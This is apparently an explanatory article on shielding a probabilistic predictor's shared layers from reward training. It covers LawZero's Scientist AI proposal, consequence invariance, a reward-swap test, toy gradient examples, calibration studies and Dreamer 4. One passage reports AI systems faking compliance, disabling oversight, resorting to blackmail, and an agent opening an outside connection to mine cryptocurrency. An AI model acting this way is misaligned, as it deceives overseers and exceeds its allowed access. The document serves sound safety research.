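# Frozen backbones and stop-gradient boundaries between probabilistic models and reward-trained heads

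## Why a predictor and a reward-trained component would share layers

In some AI systems, one part of a neural network assigns probabilities to facts or future observations, and another part chooses outputs. Engineers train the second part with reward, a number that scores how well each output turned out. The two parts often share most of their internal layers because those layers take the most compute to train. This sharing can make the predictions less accurate, since training for reward can alter the layers they depend on.

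Engineers can block that influence in several ways. They can freeze the shared layers so that updates don't change them, or cut the training signal at a chosen point (a stop-gradient). They can also confine new learning to small add-on modules (adapters), or update different parts of the network with separate procedures (separate optimizers). The choice matters a good deal in AI safety, where the Montréal nonprofit LawZero has proposed a predictor whose answers should not be influenced by their consequences.

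### Backbones, heads and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters), and passes a new list to the next layer. In a language model, the layers turn a sentence into a list of numbers called features, which carry information such as its topic and grammar. When several components read the same features, engineers call the shared layers the backbone and each component a head. Heads are usually small. If a backbone with seven billion weights outputs 4,096 features, a head that turns them into a single number can have as few as 4,097 weights, one for each feature plus a constant.

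Nobody sets these weights by hand. Training starts from some initial values and improves them against a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. For each weight the training program computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a little the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A head's own weights affect only that head's loss, but a backbone weight affects the loss of every head that uses the backbone's output. When gradient descent minimises these losses together, the gradient for a backbone weight is the sum of one term from each head. A head that contributes a large term can therefore move the backbone in a direction that doesn't help the other heads.

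A prediction loss compares an output with a recorded fact. Suppose a weather model gives rain a probability of 0.8, and it rains. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so the loss here is 0.22. If the model had given rain a probability of 0.1, the loss would have been 2.30. Over many days, the model can lower its average loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to how often it rains in each kind of weather.

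A reward is a score for what an output led to, such as a won game or a satisfied user, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes how developers train language models first on prediction and then on reward. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text. In post-training, developers typically use reinforcement learning to improve it at more specialised tasks, such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems.

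Reward can influence a network's training through several kinds of head. A policy head chooses actions, and the policy loss falls as those actions receive more reward. A value head estimates the total reward still to come, while a reward head predicts the immediate reward. Value and reward heads make predictions, but their targets depend on a reward function that somebody chose. Each of the three heads has its own loss, whose gradient can flow into the backbone.

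### What sharing saves

The main reasons to share layers are to save money and data. Training a backbone with seven billion weights takes an enormous amount of text and expensive computing. A head with a few thousand weights can be trained on far fewer examples because the backbone already turns raw input into useful features. This especially helps reward-trained heads because reward data is often scarce, as each score may require a person's judgement or a complete run of a task.

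Recent work on prediction inside reasoning models gives the same reasons. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) describes a vision-language model, one that handles images and text together, which has to predict an internal summary of an expert's solution. The designers appended a few extra tokens to the model's input and used the model's internal state at the last one as the prediction, so the existing layers do the computing instead of a separate network. The stated reason is that this keeps the method simple and economical with parameters.

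*Latent JEPA* (2026) trains a reasoning model for chemistry whose internal "thoughts" must predict an encoded version of the solution that follows. The encoder can stay frozen, follow the reasoner through slow updates, or share parameters with it. This choice determines how the prediction targets change during learning. Neither method, as described here, depends on a reward-trained head, so they provide evidence about the efficiency of sharing but little about its safety.

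### Why keep a predictor clear of reward

The worry about reward is that it trains a model to choose outputs for their effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers who train today's assistants to please are in effect training them to "care" about the consequences of what they write, and it attributes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to this training. It calls the wider problem of goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified "implicit agency".

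Some research supports the claim that reward training conflicts with prediction. LawZero cites a July 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues, which describes a trade-off in which reinforcement learning makes a model act more like a coherent agent but predict the full range of human text less well. LawZero also attributes agent-like behaviour to pre-training, because a model that imitates human writing learns to imitate human goals. It argues that reward then strengthens this existing tendency.

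There is less evidence for this specific causal explanation than for the behaviour itself. LawZero points to experiments in which models faked compliance, disabled oversight or resorted to blackmail. It also cites a case that Alibaba researchers reported in December 2025, in which an agent opened a connection out of the company's network and diverted its processors to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero concedes that such studies have tended to find signs of implicit agency without tracing it to architecture, training or data. They also don't isolate the effect of a reward gradient on shared layers, so one has to look for it in experiments that switch the gradient on and off.

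### The Scientist AI proposal

LawZero proposes building a predictor that is never trained on reward. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two interacting components, an estimator and a generator. The estimator gives probabilities for statements, for example that a spacecraft will achieve orbit or that running a piece of code will create a security risk. The generator does what an estimator does not, which is to propose hypotheses, build arguments and come up with questions.

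Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator can evaluate them neutrally and the generator's influence depends on the estimator's approval. This arrangement follows an old model from the theory of proofs, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful prover that need not be trusted.

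The case for the estimator's neutrality rests on how it is trained. It starts as a network with random weights, which is very unlikely to contain a coherent goal by accident, and it trains towards the beliefs of an idealised scientist who has no preference about how events turn out. The danger is that optimization might instil goals along the way. To address this, LawZero proposes consequence invariance, the requirement that no training signal depend on the downstream effects of the predictor's outputs. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that training rewards the system for the explanatory power of its hypotheses and never for the real-world consequences of its answers.

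*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more technical account. The estimator is now called the Predictor, and its counterpart is a learned component called the Explainer. First, software rewrites the training data to distinguish facts from claims. For example, a web page asserting that the Earth is flat becomes a true record that a certain source made that assertion on a certain date. The Predictor then learns from this dataset to assign probabilities to statements. At deployment, ordinary auditable code decides which of the Predictor's answers to release, using the Predictor itself as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm.

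Given a query, the Explainer proposes a handful of latent statements, whose truth nobody has directly observed but which would help to explain the matter. The Predictor judges whether they are true, and Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". Suppose the query is whether a drug will pass a trial, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the drug blocks the target enzyme". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.7, and gives the trial a 0.9 chance of success if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, the combined answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The system would sample several sets of statements and average the results, since it cannot go through every possible explanation. The Explainer also works during training, where its proposals give the Predictor unobserved statements to learn about.

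Neither paper settles whether the two components share weights, so the proposal leaves this design choice open. Fornasiere and colleagues write of a "separation between the two systems", but they describe a separation of roles and permissions, which two heads on one backbone could satisfy. Bengio and colleagues define the Explainer as a trained model that goes with the Predictor, and elsewhere place both kinds of reasoning "within the Predictor".

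Sharing layers is also mathematically optional. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement, in which a sampler proposes explanations and a second model uses them to estimate a probability. The estimate approximates the same value whichever sampler supplies the explanations, so in principle the sampler can use any model, including an entirely separate network. A poor sampler would presumably need more samples to reach the same accuracy.

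Cost, however, favours sharing layers. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could use the same architectures, data and computing power as a standard language model. They also specify that it should not start from an existing language model, so its developers must pay to train the backbone from scratch. The Explainer has to write sensible statements in natural language about any subject the Predictor covers, so it would need much of the same knowledge. Using two separate networks could mean paying for that training twice, and at least some developers would probably be tempted to save money by sharing layers.

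How much this matters depends on how the Explainer learns, which the papers again don't specify. Fornasiere and colleagues liken the pairing to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are, but they don't state that the generator itself trains on reward. If it did, the reward might be a mild one, such as a score for explanations that make the Predictor more accurate. Bengio and colleagues similarly ask that any learned component that selects tools be judged by how much it improves the Predictor on its training objective. It would matter more if the generator were rewarded for user approval or completed tasks, or if an agent shared a backbone with the Predictor meant to vet its actions. The design doesn't call for sharing a backbone with an agent, but the same efficiency gains would favour it.

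Bengio and colleagues' safety argument is that serious harm would usually require many wrong answers that all err in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to do severe damage to 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They give this figure only for scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. The theorem does require that training not favour the dangerous pattern too strongly, and a reward gradient running through shared layers is one way training could push many answers in the same direction at once.

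### A network with three weights

A very small network is enough to show such a push in numbers. The input is x = 1. The backbone has a single weight, w = 2, and produces a single feature, z = wx = 2. A prediction head multiplies the feature by its own weight, a = 1, and so predicts 2. The true value is also 2, so the prediction loss, defined as half the squared error, ½(az − 2)², is zero.

A second head, trained for reward, multiplies the same feature z by b = 0.5. Its output, bz = 1, represents the reward the system earns. This is a policy head reduced to one number, and its policy loss is −bz, which falls as reward rises.

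Now take one training step with a step size of 0.2 and no boundary between the reward-trained head and the backbone. The prediction loss is already as low as it can go, so its gradient on w is zero, and training on prediction alone would leave w at 2 indefinitely. The policy loss has a gradient on w of −bx = −0.5. Adding the two gives the update:

w = 2 − 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 2.1

The feature and the prediction are now both 2.1. There was no new evidence against the true value, 2. The prediction moved away from it because the other head's reward is higher when the feature is larger.

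The same step also changes the reward-trained head's weight, b. The gradient on b is −z = −2, so b rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The prediction head never uses b, so this change doesn't harm it directly, but a larger b makes the next push on w stronger. If all three weights remain free to move, the second step goes as follows.

| Quantity | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight w | 2 | 2.1 | 2.26 |
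| Prediction head a | 1 | 1 | 0.958 |
| Reward-trained head b | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.32 |
| Prediction az (truth: 2) | 2 | 2.1 | 2.165 |

By the second step, the prediction loss has begun to pull w down with a strength of 0.1, while the policy loss pulls it up with a strength of 0.9. More training on prediction doesn't necessarily remove the error. If both heads stay fixed at their starting weights, the two pulls balance at w = 2.5, where the prediction is half a unit too high.

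A prediction head that can adjust can also compensate for the change in w. With w at 2.1, lowering a to about 0.952 brings the prediction back to 2. The output is correct again, but reward has still changed the feature beneath it, and any other head that reads that feature receives the altered version. The toy example exaggerates in one respect, because the loss −bz has no lower bound and the reward-trained head can grow forever, which practical training methods usually try to prevent. Gradients on a shared weight add in the same way in a network of any size.

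Removing the −0.5 from the update of w would have kept the prediction at 2. Which methods remove it, and can reward still affect the predictor once it is removed?

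## What it means for reward to shape a shared feature

In the three-weight network, reward's influence was easy to see because the policy loss contributed −0.5 to the gradient on w. A real backbone has billions of weights and several stages of training, so nobody can find that influence by reading individual updates. A usable criterion has to apply to the training as a whole. LawZero's consequence invariance comes close, but it was written for a complete predictor and needs some adapting to fit a backbone.

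### Consequence invariance

Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the downstream consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. This applies to the loss, the rule that updates the weights, and the rule for choosing which saved copy of the network to keep. They then restate the requirement as a symmetry.

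The Predictor may still learn about consequences. If the evidence supports a 40% chance of a bank run and the Predictor answers 10%, training may penalise that answer for being wrong. But training must not penalise an answer because publishing it would cause a run. The guardrail is meant to withhold harmful answers at deployment.

The distinction is harder to draw when a forecast can change the event it describes. If announcing a 90% chance of a bank run frightens depositors into one, a predictor scored on actual outcomes does well by announcing 90%. Training would then favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training only on hypothetical questions, such as how probable the run would be if the system announced a given figure. They concede that evaluating these questions accurately is an open problem.

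The formal version starts from the set of all possible histories of the world, each with a prior probability. A shuffle, σ, rearranges these histories without changing anyone's past or the prior probability of any event. Flipping the result of every future toss of a fair coin is one example. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a predictor Q gives to y when told x, and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question. The requirement is that, for every shuffle σ,

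J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here J is the training objective, and ν is the probability that one step of training turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ.

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying Q₁ makes event A more likely and deploying Q₂ makes event B more likely, where A and B had the same prior probability. An objective that scores Q₁ higher because it brings about A would have to score Q₂ higher once a shuffle exchanges A and B. This change in scores breaks the requirement.

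The condition applies to the training process because a network with random weights makes lopsided errors and will almost never be invariant itself. Invariance also doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that always answers 0.5 is perfectly invariant. And it protects only against behaviour that the symmetries rule out. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that drifts up and down at random and is affected by published forecasts. An invariant predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It can steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They also admit that outsiders could hardly certify invariance from a system's behaviour, and they leave the exact relation between the verbal and formal versions to future work.

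### The reward-swap test

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the estimator and every step of its training should be the same whatever someone might want the predictions to bring about. They express such wants as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by preference. A reward function does the same job in a training program. This suggests testing a backbone by training the system twice with the same initial weights and random seed, changing only the reward function. If the backbone's final parameters differ, reward has shaped them. A backbone is insulated if its parameters would be the same under any reward function.

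The three-weight network fails this test. One step moves the shared weight w from 2 to 2.1 with the original reward, bz, and from 2 to 1.9 with the opposite reward, −bz. If the training program removes the policy loss's term from the update of w, w stays at 2 in both runs and the backbone passes. The reward-trained head's weight, b, still ends at 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the other, but b isn't part of the backbone.

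On a large network, two identical runs can drift apart because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order. The tester should measure that drift by repeating a run with the reward unchanged. The new reward also has to rank outcomes differently. Many algorithms rescale rewards before using them, so doubling every reward might change nothing. Even then, one matching pair of runs doesn't prove insulation, because insulation is a claim about every possible reward function. Proving it requires showing that no path leads from the reward to the backbone.

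Reward can shape a shared feature through four paths. Gradients from a policy or value loss can flow into the backbone, as can gradients from a reward-prediction loss. Reward can also affect the training data, through a reward-trained policy that influences what the system observes, and it can affect which trained model the developers keep. Repeating only the weight updates on fixed data will detect the two gradient paths. Detecting the other two requires repeating everything from data collection to the choice of the final model.

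The swap test and consequence invariance can disagree. Suppose the reward is a score for accurate forecasts of events that have already happened. Replacing it with a different accuracy score would change the weights, so the backbone fails the swap test. It can still meet LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance, because no training signal depended on the effects of a forecast. Now suppose developers train several backbones purely on prediction and keep the one whose answers users liked best. If user ratings aren't part of the reward function, swapping that function wouldn't change the backbone, so it passes the swap test. But LawZero's rule on choosing saved copies forbids selecting a backbone this way.

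A backbone can also pass the swap test and still encode goals. LawZero argues that a model picks up human goals from the text it imitates in pre-training. If engineers freeze such a model and attach a new reward-trained head, the backbone keeps those goals and passes the test whichever reward they choose. The test also doesn't detect the effects of reward from a training stage that the tester doesn't repeat. For example, a backbone taken from a chat assistant carries the effects of the assistant's original reward training, and swapping the reward of a head added later won't reveal them.

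### Encoding, readability and use

"Reward shaped this feature" can mean three different things, which we can distinguish with a small example. Let s be +1 if the evidence points to rain and −1 if it points to dry weather. Let m be +1 if the user hopes for rain and −1 if not. Suppose the backbone outputs two features, s and s × m.

These features encode the user's hope, because multiplying them together gives m. But a head that can only take a weighted sum of its inputs can't recover it. If all four combinations of s and m are equally common, neither feature is correlated with m. Now suppose training changes the backbone so that it outputs s and m directly. The backbone encodes the same information as before, but a weighted sum can now recover the user's hope. Whether the forecast changes depends on the prediction head. If its weight on m is zero, the user's hope doesn't affect the forecast,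 and if the weight is positive, the forecast leans towards what the user wants to hear.

So reward might change what the features encode, how easily a simple readout recovers it, or which heads use it. The swap test covers encoding and readability, which depend on the backbone's parameters, but not use, which depends on the heads' weights. It's also stricter than necessary, because two backbones can have different parameters and still compute the same features.

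Researchers usually measure readability with a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to recover some fact from a network's internal features. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, in *Predicting vs. Acting*, which LawZero cites for a trade-off between acting and predicting. They compared the base model, trained only to predict text, with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. The probes used features from layer 28 of 32 to predict words up to three places beyond the next one.

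The probes predicted the RLHF model's own upcoming text better than the base model's. The RLHF model also writes more predictable text, which could explain the result even if its features contain no more information about the future. When the researchers tested each model's features on the other model's text, the base model's features predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's features predicted the base model's. Li and colleagues suggest that the RLHF model may hold only a subset of the base model's information. A linear probe can't settle this, because information it fails to find may still be there in a less readable form. Bengio and colleagues similarly concede that their arguments don't rule out that their Predictor's hidden layers contain conclusions that never appear in its answers.

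### When a forecast assumes success

There is a branch of theory in which reward changes beliefs by an exact formula. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes how to turn the choice of actions into a problem of probability. The method adds an artificial yes-or-no variable to each time step, which stands for "this step was optimal" and has probability exp(reward). It then works out which histories are likely, given that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule,

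P(history | success) ∝ P(history) × exp(total reward)

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 99% chance of an outcome worth 0. The good outcome gets a weight of 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.484, and the other gets 0.99 × e⁰ = 0.99. Dividing by the total gives the good outcome a probability of 1.484 / 2.474, or about 60%. (Since e⁵ is greater than 1, it can't itself be a probability. Levine notes that one can subtract the maximum reward from every reward, or treat the exponentials as unnormalised weights, and here either method gives the same 60%.)

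The 60% is the correct probability that this happened given that things went well, but it's badly wrong as a forecast of what the action will do. Under the true probabilities, the action is worth 0.05 on average. The method instead values it at the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), which is ln 2.474, or about 0.91, so a planner using it would turn down a guaranteed 0.9 to take the gamble. Bad outcomes have little effect on this value. If the 99% outcome were worth −100, the true average would be −98.95, but the method would still value the action at about 0.39. Levine explains that the planner in effect acts as if it could influence the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, and so could avoid unlucky results. Researchers call such dynamics optimistic.

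The standard fix is to hold the starting state and the dynamics at their true probabilities and let only the policy change. The value of an action then depends on the ordinary average over next states, and the gamble is worth 0.05 again. Levine's derivation imposes this as a constraint on probability distributions and assumes the true dynamics are available. In a neural network, the engineer has to learn the dynamics from data and keep the policy's objective from altering them. If the policy and the dynamics model share a backbone, freezing only the dynamics head isn't enough, because its output probabilities also depend on the features it receives from the backbone.

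Some designers deliberately make the model optimistic about reward. In ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model by prediction and then plans inside it. A more accurate model doesn't always lead to better actions, because the policy may lead the agent to the few situations where the model is wrong. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, which favors model transitions that look real and lead to high reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the policy's reward is reduced where the simulation looks false.

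The model that maximises this objective multiplies each history's true probability by its total reward, rather than by the exponential of that reward, so it distorts probabilities less than the model in Levine's review. If the 1% outcome has a total reward of 5 and the alternative has 1 (this method needs positive rewards), the outcome's probability rises to about 4.8%, where the exponential version would give 36%. The distortion was still visible in experiments. In a 10-by-10 grid, random noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability, but in the learned model the noise pushed it towards the goal. In a simulated robot task, the model's puck slid towards the gripper before the gripper had touched it.

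The optimism seems to have helped in the grid, where the agent learned faster than one that used the correct dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that their objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, so the optimism doesn't inflate the agent's estimate of its own success. That guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect and its penalty is included in the policy's reward, and in the robot tasks they had to drop the penalty from that reward because it discouraged exploration. They also tested every policy in the real environment or simulator, where a false belief about the puck would show up as failure. A guardrail gets no such correction before it approves an action, so the same optimism would lead it to approve risky actions because they might succeed.

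### How reward training changes a language model's probabilities

When a language model writes, its actions are words, and the dynamics are trivial: the text simply grows by the chosen word. Reward therefore has no random world to distort, but it does change the probabilities of the words. Developers usually limit the change with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal result is

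new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 1, an answer with a reward of 5 rises from a probability of 1% to 60% if every alternative has a reward of 0. With β = 5, it rises only to 2.7%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes such training as redistributing probability within what the base model had already learned. After reward training, the probabilities no longer predict what people write, as they did in the base model. This matters only if they are used for something other than choosing words.

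In 2024, Li and colleagues tested how well released RLHF versions of the open models Llama 2 and OLMo predicted text from nine collections, including scientific papers, news and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF versions consistently did worse than their base models, even on the assistant conversations. They still lagged behind after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from the same collections, so a little more training was evidently not enough to restore their ability to predict. Li and colleagues leave open whether the information was gone or merely unused.

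They also found a possible reason for the loss. When the RLHF models continued their own text, the most likely next word had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Of 100 answers to the same prompt, about 60 contained the same run of ten tokens (words or word fragments). Li and colleagues argue that an agent needs this predictability to plan a long answer, whereas a model of the world has to preserve real uncertainty. They suggest that future systems might combine separate models for acting and predicting. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because Llama 2's chat version, for example, also went through supervised training on example conversations, which could account for some of the difference.

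More recent studies have looked mostly at calibration. A model is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why base models are often calibrated. Under this theory, the ordinary prediction loss should produce calibrated answers on familiar kinds of question, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, but doesn't rule it out.

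Comparisons of finished models mostly fit this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises results on multiple-choice questions, where base models are reasonably calibrated and instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. It attributes this partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can never lower the score. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the RLHF version of Llama 2 gave more varied answers to paraphrases of the same question than its base model did.

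Base models aren't always a good standard for calibration, though. On mathematical reasoning, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found expected calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested, nearly always because the model was overconfident. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct, then made the overconfidence worse.

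*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reward, because it trained the same base models either on example answers with the ordinary prediction loss or with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods improved accuracy. GRPO improved it more but left the models overconfident, while the prediction loss gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. It also found that nearly all the sampled answers were already highly confident, so there were almost no well-calibrated answers for the reward to reinforce.

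A reward for correct answers encourages overconfidence even when such answers exist. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today, and the reward is 1 for naming the right weather and 0 otherwise. A model that says "rain" with probability 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that always says "rain" earns 0.7. Reward therefore pushes the probability of the word "rain" towards 1, although the evidence supports only 0.7. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also traces overconfidence in GRPO-style training to the reward, because the algorithm sets how strongly to reinforce an answer from its reward alone and ignores the model's uncertainty.

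The result changes if the model states a probability p and the reward is minus the squared error (the Brier score). If the answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 1 gives an average reward of −0.30, while stating 0.7 gives −0.21, the highest possible average. A scoring rule is called proper if the average score is highest when the model states the honest probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a Brier term to the usual reward for correctness and proved that the combined reward is highest for answers that are both accurate and calibrated. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration, while the combined reward improved it and kept accuracy high.

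Forecasting studies show the same thing on real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on the outcomes of past questions and tested them on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Its best single model had a calibration error of 0.067 and a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. *Future-as-Label* (2026) rewarded forecasts with a logarithmic score and tested them on 500 synthetic questions and 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. Accuracy and calibration both improved steadily during training, and the trained model beat prompting methods applied to much larger models. However, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and recommends remedies such as stopping early.

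*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) comes close to a reward-swap test, since it trained variants of one model on different scoring rules. On 965 held-out questions, the variant trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. Their weights must therefore differ, which would fail the swap test. Yet every variant forecast better than the base model, with a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error. A failed swap test shows that reward has reached the weights, but finding out whether it has done any harm requires measuring the predictions separately.

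## Frozen weights

The simplest way to keep the policy loss from changing the backbone is to stop updating the backbone altogether. The training program skips frozen weights whenever it applies an update. In the three-weight network, freezing w removes the policy loss's contribution of −0.5 from its update, so w and the prediction both stay at 2. The reward-trained head learns as before.

Freezing also stops the backbone from learning anything new about the world, and no head can supply a feature that the backbone never computes. A head can still rescale an existing feature. If the true value changed from 2 to 3, for example, the prediction head could compensate by raising its own weight a from 1 to 1.5.

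### Gradients through a frozen weight

A frozen weight doesn't change, but gradients can still pass through it to trainable weights that come before it. Suppose the toy network has an extra weight, v = 1, in front of the backbone. The raw input is u = 1, and the backbone now receives x = vu. The reward-trained head's output is bwvu = 0.5 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the policy loss is −bwvu. With w frozen, the gradient of that loss on v is

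−bwu = −0.5 × 2 × 1 = −1

With a step size of 0.2, v rises from 1 to 1.2. Freezing w keeps only w fixed, so the feature z still changes, to 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, and the prediction is also 2.4. The true value is still 2, so the prediction is 0.4 too high, compared with 0.1 after one step in the original network, which had no v to train.

The result of the reward-swap test depends on what the tester includes in the backbone. With the opposite reward, v falls to 0.8 while w stays at 2, so the backbone passes only if it excludes v.

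Engineers often rely on gradients passing through frozen layers. For example, they can connect a camera to a frozen language model by training a small image encoder in front of it, which could not learn otherwise. If reward trains that encoder and the predictor reads its output, reward can change the predictions without changing the frozen weights. To prevent this, engineers have to freeze everything before the predictor's output or give the predictor a separate input that reward training doesn't affect.

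Some networks also normalise their features with running averages of recent data. These averages aren't trainable weights, so they keep changing unless the engineer freezes them too.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a system that freezes its backbone for only part of training. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. Its main goal was to find a diamond, which requires collecting wood and then making better and better tools, up to an iron pickaxe. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

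Training has three phases, the first of which involves no reward. A tokenizer with 400 million weights learns to compress video frames into short lists of numbers by reconstructing images after the training program deletes up to 90% of their patches. The program then freezes the tokenizer and trains a transformer with 1.6 billion weights on its output. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, passes information between pieces of its input, called tokens. This transformer is the world model, and it learns to predict the next frames, given the player's actions, by removing noise from corrupted versions of those frames.

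In phase 2, Hafner and colleagues turn the world model into an agent. They insert "agent tokens" into the transformer and give each one a description of the current task. They then attach a policy head and a reward head to the output at those tokens. The policy head learns to imitate the recorded players, and the reward head learns to predict rewards, which are 1 when the player completes one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and 0 otherwise. The video-prediction loss continues, and all these losses train the same transformer.

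In this phase, the agent tokens can attend to every other token, but no other token can attend to them, so telling the agent to look for diamonds can't directly change the world model's predictions. This restriction applies only to the forward pass, so gradients from the policy and reward-prediction losses still flow back through the agent tokens into the transformer's shared weights.

The other precaution is to train the policy head and the video prediction on different data. Half of the video clips are drawn uniformly from the recordings, and the other half show players completing a task. The policy head imitates only the successful clips, while the video-prediction loss uses only the uniform ones, in order "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose 30 out of 100 jumps across lava succeed in the uniform clips, and the successful clips add another 100 jumps that all succeed. A world model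 trained on both sets would learn a success rate of 65% (130 in 200) instead of 30%. It would be too optimistic, like Levine's planner, but because of the choice of data.

Phase 3 uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to train the policy head and a new value head. The transformer and all other heads stay frozen. Starting from a recorded moment, the transformer generates imaginary video while the policy head chooses actions. The reward head scores each step, and the value head learns from those scores. The policy loss makes an action more likely if the results were better than the value head predicted and less likely if they were worse. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy head from phase 2.

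The percentages below compare success rates over 1,000 hour-long games. The imitation agents use the same recordings, and one starts from Gemma 3, Google's open model for images and text.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 after phase 2 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0 |
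| Dreamer 4 after phase 3 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows use the same transformer, so the improvement between them comes entirely from the heads. Reward training raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is weaker evidence because 0.7% is only seven games.

Hafner and colleagues mention in a footnote that training the whole transformer in phase 3 gives a small additional benefit but takes more computation. It also requires keeping the losses for video prediction, reward prediction and the original policy, so that the transformer can still perform those tasks. Keeping them makes sense because the imaginary game, its scores and the player all depend on the same weights, so an update meant for the player would also change the other two. The earlier losses would limit that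 change but might not prevent it, just as the prediction loss in the toy network couldn't keep w at 2.

### When a frozen backbone is insulated

It's tempting to say that reward can't shape a frozen backbone because nothing can. But a backbone is frozen only for some period, while insulation depends on its whole history. The argument needs four premises:

1. No update changes the backbone while the reward-trained heads learn.
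2. The backbone's earlier training contained no information about the reward.
3. Nobody chose this backbone because of the reward it led to.
4. Nobody unfreezes it later and trains it on reward.

Together, these conditions imply that the backbone's weights don't depend on reward. If one is missing, the weights might depend on reward even though the backbone was frozen throughout reinforcement learning.

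Dreamer 4 meets the requirement that no update reach the backbone during reinforcement learning. The tokenizer is also frozen by then, so no trainable weight comes before the transformer the way v came before w. Repeating only phase 3 with a different reward would leave exactly the same transformer.

The argument fails because of how Dreamer 4's transformer was trained earlier. In phase 2, the reward-prediction loss sends gradients into the transformer, so rewarding different events would have produced different weights. Reward also enters through the imitation loss. Although this loss isn't designed to raise reward, it uses clips chosen because they show a rewarded task, and different rewards would select different clips. A proper swap test has to repeat phase 2 as well, and the transformer would almost certainly fail it. The tokenizer would pass, since it was trained only to reconstruct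 images.

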